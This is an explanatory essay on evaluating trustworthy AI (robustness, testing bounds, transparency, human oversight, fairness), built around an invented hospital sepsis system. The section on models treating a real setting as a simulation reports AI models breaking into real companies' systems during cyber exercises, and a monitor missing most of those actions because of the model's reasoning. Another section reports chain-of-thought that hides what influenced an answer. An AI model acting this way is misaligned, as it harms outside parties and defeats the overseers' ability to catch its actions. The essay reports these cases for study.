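Here x is a patient's record, y is the correct answer for that patient, and f(x) is the software's answer. L is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over patients. S(x) is the set of permitted changes, meaning all versions of the record that the software should treat the same way. Worst-case error counts the software as right about a patient only if it is right on every version.

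Of 1,000 patients in the invented hospital, the software missed 10 with sepsis and raised false alarms for 95 without it, so its average error is 10.5%. Suppose S(x) lets the heart rate vary by three beats a minute, to allow for errors in the monitor. A change that small can move a score across the threshold of 60. If this happens for 60 patients the software had classified correctly, the worst-case error is 16.5%.

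A tester could also let the heart rate vary by fifteen beats per minute, and worst-case error would rise further. But a difference that large can be a real sign of illness, and the software should then change its answer. The tester also has to decide whether S(x) includes a missing blood result, a temperature typed in Fahrenheit, or a record that an intruder has altered. The tester cannot make these choices from the data, because they are judgements about which differences should not matter and which hazards the software has to handle.

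The judgement about what S(x) contains can decide the result. If it contains only the original record, the average and worst-case errors are equal and any software looks perfectly robust. If it contains every possible record, any software that ever changes its answer has a worst-case error of 100%. Software that never gives a warning is wrong only about the 50 patients with sepsis, so both its errors are 5% whatever the set. It is perfectly robust and has a lower average error than the real product, but it is useless.

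Researchers can also measure how much accuracy falls when conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives a robustness of 0.9. The researchers tested 15 models on web research and customer service tasks. They reworded each task five ways, introduced faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but they varied widely in how they handled rewording, so nearly all of them would have seemed robust in a test without it.

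This ratio averages over the changes, so several harmless rewordings can hide a disastrous one. Rabanser and colleagues avoid a similar problem by leaving safety out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a system fails at a rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

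**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 1 in 20. So 300 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the 30,000 to about 47,000.

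Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also have to analyse how each part can fail and what happens when it does.

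The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. The sepsis software scores each patient every fifteen minutes, so a ward of 30 patients produces 2,880 scores a day and passes 30,000 in eleven days. But those scores might come from only 100 people. If a patient's beta blockers cause a wrong score at noon, they will probably cause another at 12:15. The evidence is therefore closer to 100 trials than to 30,000, which makes the bound closer to 3% than to 1 in 10,000.

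Assuming that two systems fail independently can make a second check look better than it is. If each system misses 20% of cases independently, both will miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warns against multiplying failure rates without evidence of independence.

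Finally, the trials have to take place under the conditions of use. Suppose the hospital defines a serious failure as a low score for a patient who is already in septic shock, the stage at which blood pressure falls dangerously. It finds no such failure in 30,000 admissions, so the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. The hospital then merges with a cancer centre that sends it 300 patients a month. Chemotherapy can suppress the white blood cells that normally multiply during an infection, so the software may be worse at recognising sepsis in these patients.

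The 30,000 admissions provide no upper bound on the software's failure rate for the new patients. After a month without a serious failure among them, the bound is 1%, a hundred times higher than before. Getting it back to 1 in 10,000 would take 100 such months, and the manufacturer would probably have changed the software by then. The old bound may not hold for the hospital as a whole either. If cancer patients make up a tenth of admissions and the software fails for 1 in 100 of them, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

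More ordinary requirements are also hard to check. If 20 of the cancer patients develop sepsis in the first year and the software flags 16, it has caught exactly the 80% the hospital requires. But the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. The hospital could learn more and sooner by running the software on the cancer centre's old records, if they contain the same measurements.

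Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They add that the evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. After the merger, the hospital still has its definition of failure, but it has no evidence of reliability for some of its patients.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) comes close to measuring worst-case error in language models. It uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has three close variants, with different names, wording or layout. The final test has 136 of these families, or 544 questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, the paper estimates how often a model would answer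 all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which scores whole families, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences on a single try could become large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families.

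A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time if its errors were random. The best models do better because their errors are concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

Recurring errors should be easier to find, but it is hard to guess where they will be. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, usually only one of the family's four versions caused it. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. So a hospital that used one company's model to check another's could get the same wrong answer twice.

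Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors, and that extra reasoning helped much less with these. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for whole families fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3.1 on vision. A hospital that wants a model to read photographs of paper charts can't expect longer reasoning to make it dependable.

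To expose weaknesses, the researchers kept a question or variant only if at least one model on a panel of mostly older models got it wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The figures also don't show that people are more dependable. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, below the best models' rate, and the researchers did not test them on repeats or variants.

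### Monitoring after release

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical argument for monitoring AI systems continuously. Guardrails are constraints meant to make a system refuse prohibited requests, and adversarial prompts are written to get around them. NIST's Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed that there are limits to what one can prove within a system that has a finite number of rules. Even if a developer blocks every attack discovered so far, some other attack will still work.

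NIST concludes that developers should give up "one and done" security. It recommends using "red teams" to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

The proof covers only the worst case. It shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or how often an ordinary user would enter it by accident. It also has little bearing on the sepsis software, which takes no prompts. The reason to monitor that software is the statistical one, that its patients change, so the hospital needs a regular sample of recent cases more than a red team.

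Monitoring also requires a record of how much people use the system. Pan and colleagues show why, using reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports list each time a car left autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by the number of these events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and after accounting for this, the fall could have been due to chance. A hospital that logs only the cases its software missed, and not how many patients it scored, could not calculate a rate.

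### When a model treats a real setting as a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required retrieving a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

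In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote. It attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

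The three models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

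It is unclear which item on a framework's list these models failed. They were arguably robust by the ISO definition, since they kept performing their task when circumstances changed. They fail only NIST's additional requirement that a system limit harm in an unexpected setting. The research model best fits the description "a failure of robustness", because it misidentified the setting and stopped once it had identified it correctly. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, so the description fits it poorly.

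This seems to be a failure of safety, because the models damaged other people's property. But the ISO definition of safety covers only "defined conditions", and the organisers had defined the conditions as a network with no way out. Read literally, the definition would allow the models to be safe under those conditions and still attack real companies outside them, which makes it useless in the cases where people most need it. A safe system should be careful when it is unclear whether its actions have real effects. Mythos 5's case is mainly a failure of safety because it was not careful, and because better evidence barely changed its behaviour, so a mistaken belief doesn't explain much of what it did.

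Oversight also failed. People had misconfigured the network, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred on an isolated network. It later tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

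Pan and colleagues classify incidents like these as failures at four levels at once: a technical component, the agent's checks on its own progress, its conduct, and the governance around it. This classification is more accurate than any single label, but neither it nor the frameworks establish which failure to fix first. The European guidelines treat robustness and safety as one requirement, which would cover the models' behaviour, and would put the missing supervision under another. NIST separates safety from robustness and treats human intervention as a means to safety. The label matters because an organiser can fix a failure of oversight by closing the network, but the developer has to retrain the model to fix a failure of safety. Anthropic is working on both because it holds that a model should behave well even when other protections fail.

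Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. None had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so clean results could not limit how high the failure rate might be in those conditions. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

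## Transparency, explanation and human oversight

Anthropic could read what its models wrote during the break-ins, but at first that writing led it to misjudge them. Frameworks call for transparency on the assumption that information helps people tell whether a system deserves their trust, and for human oversight on the assumption that an informed person will catch the system's mistakes. Experiments support both assumptions only under fairly narrow conditions.

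### What the patient, nurse, auditor and developer need

NIST uses transparency to mean what happened in a system, explainability to mean how it reached a decision, and interpretability to mean why. Without traceability, nobody can later establish what happened. For example, a hospital that did not store a patient's score, or the blood results behind it, cannot reconstruct the warning. People also have to be told that an AI system is involved before any explanation, because a patient cannot ask about a score she has never heard of.

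EU law already includes a disclosure duty for chatbots. The duty kept its August 2026 start date when the rules for high-risk systems were delayed, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. It would apply if the hospital used a chatbot to answer patients' questions, but it does not cover the sepsis software that triggered the patient's blood test, because that software does not interact with her.

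NIST says that the right information depends on a person's role and knowledge. For the sepsis system, the roles differ a good deal.

| Person | Question | Information that helps | Information that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did they take my blood, and whom can I ask about it? | Software raised the alarm, its alarms are often false, and a named doctor can discuss it | The weight of each measurement in the score |
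| Nurse | Should I act on this warning now? | What raised the score, and which results are missing or hours old | A description of the training data |
| Auditor | Does the system work as well as the hospital says? | Every score and outcome, including those of patients it did not flag | An explanation of one score |
| Developer | Why did it miss this patient? | The code, the training data and the exact inputs | The average detection rate |

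A manufacturer could therefore give full information to the auditor but none to the patient, and the question of whether the system is transparent would have no single answer. Giving everyone all the information would not solve the problem, because the auditor's logs would overwhelm the nurse and expose other patients' records.

NIST also writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by helping people understand it. That should be true only of good systems. A nurse who learns that the software misses two thirds of cases ought to lose confidence in it, and that is a benefit of transparency too. NIST says more plausibly that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. On this view, transparency justifies trust only indirectly, by allowing somebody to check the system.

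### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Users are the obvious people to do the checking, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they can. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

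The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions most accurately, so they understood the model better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though accepting them would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

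The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not, even though they were in the best position to notice the error. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. For the nurse, a one-line notice that this patient takes beta blockers may help more than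 a full display of how the software computes its score.

### Explanations and agreement

Other researchers had reported that explanations make people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would usually have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such a task, people can improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

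Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also explained its recommendation. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did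 not happen on the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. The lack of benefit was probably not due to poor explanations, since those that one of the researchers wrote for the reviews did not work significantly better.

The 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found much the same with a current language model. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Those shown the most information also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict.

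| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The gain of five points depends on the AI's accuracy. If the advice had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the two groups would have scored 55.8% and 56.4%. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the extra information would have lowered people's scores. Both groups would have done better, scoring 75%, if they had always followed the AI's actual advice.

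Participants also followed the advice more often when they could see that the two separate verdicts agreed, but they did not become more sceptical when the verdicts conflicted. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Outside the laboratory, agreement often does indicate this, so participants may have been applying a sensible rule where it did not work. But a hospital could cause the same mistake by displaying two scores based on the same faulty blood result.

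The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found a benefit from AI assistance but no further benefit from explanations, and research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim. If so, the content of an explanation matters more than whether one is given. For example, if the software reports that a patient's white cell count has doubled since midnight, a nurse can check the chart. If it reports only that the patient resembles earlier cases, the nurse has to agree or disagree without being able to check.

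### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

An explanation can also be false. By the usual definition, which Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg gave in 2020, a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction" (quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026). The apartment formula was faithful because it was the model. Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, but nothing guarantees that this text contains what determined the answer.

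Researchers often test this by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out, and that the rate of faithful accounts was as low as 25% for some types of hint. On the ward, a language model might read in the notes that a senior doctor suspects a virus, therefore lower its estimate of the risk of sepsis, and then mention only temperature and blood pressure in its explanation.

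Many products show users the final answer but not the chain of thought. Across 12 models with public weights, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28.6%. An auditor who can read the reasoning therefore has a much better record than a nurse who sees only the answer. However, these figures come from a keyword search, and text can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it.

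A model may acknowledge some kinds of hint far more often than others, so a single rate can be misleading. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Testing it only with harmful hints would have made it seem almost perfectly candid.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but can be "performative" when the model already has an answer and keeps writing. An auditor could therefore give more weight to the steps of a long dose calculation than to the reasons a model gives for an easy judgement. The models in the hint experiments are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's harmful actions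 once researchers removed the model's reasoning, which suggests that reading a model's reasoning can still make an overseer worse at catching harmful actions.

### What developers disclose

When a hospital buys software that runs on another company's language model, the hospital and its supplier both depend on what the model's developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk testing and use after release. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places.

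The fall is partly an effect of the method. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and, for six companies, had to search for the information themselves. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but these comparisons also mix the old indicators with the new. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published before, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

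The index measures how much a company discloses, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models work better than other companies'. The most useful finding for a hospital may be that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. If a model had already seen the questions in a medical exam, a high mark would be weak evidence of how well it would do with new patients.

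### Forms of human oversight

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines name three forms of oversight, which Kowald and colleagues define by how closely people are involved. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in individual decisions, as when the nurse decides whether to act on each warning. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while somebody monitors it, as would happen if an agent ordered blood tests and a nurse watched, ready to stop it. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. In a hospital, this might be a committee of senior staff.

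The labels describe a person's position, which may come without any real control. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in California, was in the loop when the sepsis alert appeared, but by her account she needed a doctor's approval to override it. Putting someone in the loop for every decision may also be impossible, and Kowald and colleagues note that the European group itself thought it was in many cases.

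### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
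- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- stop it safely.

The second item is unusual because it makes a finding from research on pilots and factory operators part of a legal duty. But it requires only awareness, and in experiments automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify a machine's output. A nurse could remember everything from a course on automation bias and still follow a false alarm. The article also omits one of the two errors that Parasuraman and Riley described, relying too little on automation. On a ward where most warnings are false, nurses may be more likely to ignore a correct one.

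*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that responsibility is divided unevenly between the provider (here the manufacturer) and the deployer (the hospital). The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Yet the hospital controls much of what causes automation bias. People miss more of a machine's failures when they have other tasks to do, and a manufacturer cannot reduce the number of patients a nurse has, though it can put a reminder on the screen.

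Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is harder to test whether a nurse remains aware of a bias, because that depends on the nurse, the shift and the last few warnings.

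The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. But this rule need not apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under the law. Police are among the users for whom there is direct evidence of overtrust. London officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

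### The case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses the London figure as one piece of evidence for a broader argument. The paper examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these three approaches gives reliable protection.

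An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one with a click. Even people with real discretion often use it badly. US judges have frequently overridden a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, but they suggest that overseers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that people who are free to disagree tend to do so in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

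In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that underlies these findings. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask the same people to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems easier to adopt and leave the blame with the wrong people. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The sepsis manufacturer could similarly advertise how many cases its software catches and blame the nurse for those it misses.

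The second objection is stronger than the first, because it would hold even if overseers did well. The evidence on whether they can do well is more mixed than Green suggests. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI help beat both the AI and people working alone. Green also cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the used-car experiment, about two-thirds of the advice that participants rejected was right. If they had rejected advice at random, the share would have been three-quarters, so they had some ability to spot errors, though not enough to beat the AI. This seems to be the usual result, since a review of 106 experiments cited in the same paper found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

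Bainbridge's problem is also less severe when the overseer has information the software lacks. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, could see that extra fluid might harm a patient with a dialysis catheter without having to predict sepsis better than the software. Oversight probably works best in such cases, and worst when a nurse has the same numbers as the software and less time to read them.

Green's remedy is institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm works. It would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm as planned, through experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could start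 using the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. If the agency went ahead, it would keep tracking how staff use and override the algorithm.

The invented hospital could carry out most of the first stage in a few weeks. It could give its nurses records of past patients with the software's scores, including enough wrong scores to see how the nurses respond to them. If the nurses rejected wrong scores hardly more often than right ones, the hospital could not count their review as a safeguard. It would then have to improve the software, change how warnings appear, or not use the software.

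Green would generally leave decisions to people alone until there is evidence that an algorithm improves them. That is a sensible default for software that recommends keeping someone in jail. It is riskier for software that detects sepsis, because patients it would have caught may go untreated for hours while the hospital is still testing the software.

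## Fairness and its conflicts with accuracy and privacy

The hospital has to decide what fairness means before anyone can check whether the sepsis software is fair. Nearly every framework lists fairness, and researchers have developed many ways to measure it. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed work on the seven European requirements in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and found that fairness had the most developed measures. Many of these measures conflict with each other, and some also conflict with accuracy or privacy.

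### Three statistical criteria and one example

Suppose the hospital runs the software on 2,000 patients whom doctors suspect of having a serious infection. Half are over 70 and half are younger. Sepsis develops in 500 of the older patients and 200 of the younger ones. In each group, the software flags 80% of the cases, and 80% of its warnings are correct. The table applies three of the four criteria defined in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

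| Criterion | What it compares | Older patients | Younger patients | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all patients flagged | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | No |
| Equal error rates: missed cases | Share of sepsis cases not flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | Yes |
| Equal error rates: false alarms | Share of patients without sepsis flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | No |
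| Equal predictive value | Share of warnings that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | Yes |

The manufacturer and a patients' association could both use standard definitions of fairness and still disagree about this software. The manufacturer could call it fair because it catches the same share of cases in both groups and its warnings are equally likely to be correct in both. The association could call it unfair because an older patient without sepsis is four times as likely as a younger one to have an unnecessary blood test.

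The gap in false alarms follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova gives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

**False alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D**

Here p is the share of the group that has the condition (its base rate), V is the share of warnings that are correct, and D is the share of cases detected. V and D are both 0.8 in each group, so the last two factors multiply to 0.2. But p/(1 − p) is 1 for older patients and 0.25 for younger ones, so their false alarm rates are 20% and 5%. Whenever two groups have the same V and the same D but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the software never raises a false alarm.

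At this level of accuracy, the hospital can therefore only choose which inequality to accept:

- It could let false alarms among younger patients rise to 20%. They would then have 160 false alarms instead of 40, and only half of their warnings would be correct.
- It could cut false alarms among older patients to 5% and keep 80% of their warnings correct. The software would then catch only 100 of their 500 cases, instead of 400.
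- It could require equal selection rates, with 350 warnings in each group. Even perfect software would then miss 150 older patients with sepsis and raise 150 false alarms among younger ones.

A hospital screening for sepsis would probably insist on equal detection rates and accept the extra false alarms, because a missed case is usually far worse than a needless blood test. False alarms matter much more when a score helps decide who stays in jail.

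### The impossibility theorem

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. The result concerns three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of patients who score 70 have sepsis. Balance for the positive class means that patients with sepsis have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for patients without sepsis.

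The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The example shows why. Let a be the average score, as a probability, of patients with sepsis, and b the average for patients without it. Balance makes a and b the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's overall average equal its base rate:

**Older patients: 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5**

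**Younger patients: 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2**

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so every patient with sepsis would have to score 100 and everyone else 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

Smola and Smola (2026) report in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that passing a finite list of statistical criteria never certifies that a model is completely fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, the model may still violate some criterion that is not on the list. That criterion could be one that nobody cares about, such as a requirement that two blood results vary together in the same way in both groups, so a hospital can still make a useful list of the differences that matter to it.

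### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records in the two years after they were scored. The figures below come from their report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

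| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Not rearrested, but scored as higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored as low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher-risk scores that were correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, which the last row supports. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants, especially those the program wrongly labels as future criminals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that each side was right by its own measure. A judge reading a score needs to know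 how often such scores are correct, while a defendant who would not reoffend needs to know how often the program is wrong about people like him.

Under Chouldechova's identity, the difference in rearrest rates accounts for much of the gap in false alarms. Suppose COMPAS had detected the same share of reoffenders among white defendants as among Black defendants, and its higher-risk scores had been correct equally often. The false alarm rate for white defendants would still have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, because a smaller share of white defendants were rearrested.

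The data also contained an error because the reporters kept some rearrested people whose two years were not yet over but left out comparable people who had not been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the error rates, so the main finding stands.

A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the US but 29% of drug arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the one in the table, and a program that predicts arrests well reproduces police bias.

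Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model so that it rated Black defendants and other defendants as high risk at similar rates. Its measured accuracy fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for the others. They argue that this is not a real loss to society, because the rearrest data used to measure accuracy are biased. This bias is a good reason to distrust the measured loss, but it does not show that the real loss is zero. As they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

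Hospital records can have the same fault. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one ethnic group, the records will wrongly list some of those patients as free of sepsis. Software that misses the same patients will then appear to be correct about them.

### Discrimination, procedure and individuals

COMPAS fails even Northpointe's own test when women are compared with men. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants with high-risk scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were rearrested within two years. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. That version could give a woman and a man with identical records different scores, which a court might see as sex discrimination.

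Non-discrimination law generally prohibits treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. In many countries it also prohibits neutral rules that put a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A difference in rates, which the statistical criteria measure, may be evidence of discrimination, but a court also has to consider the reason for it. US hiring guidelines from 1978, for example, contain a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the majority's. The sepsis software flags younger patients at two-fifths of the rate for older ones, but this is obviously justified because fewer younger patients have sepsis.

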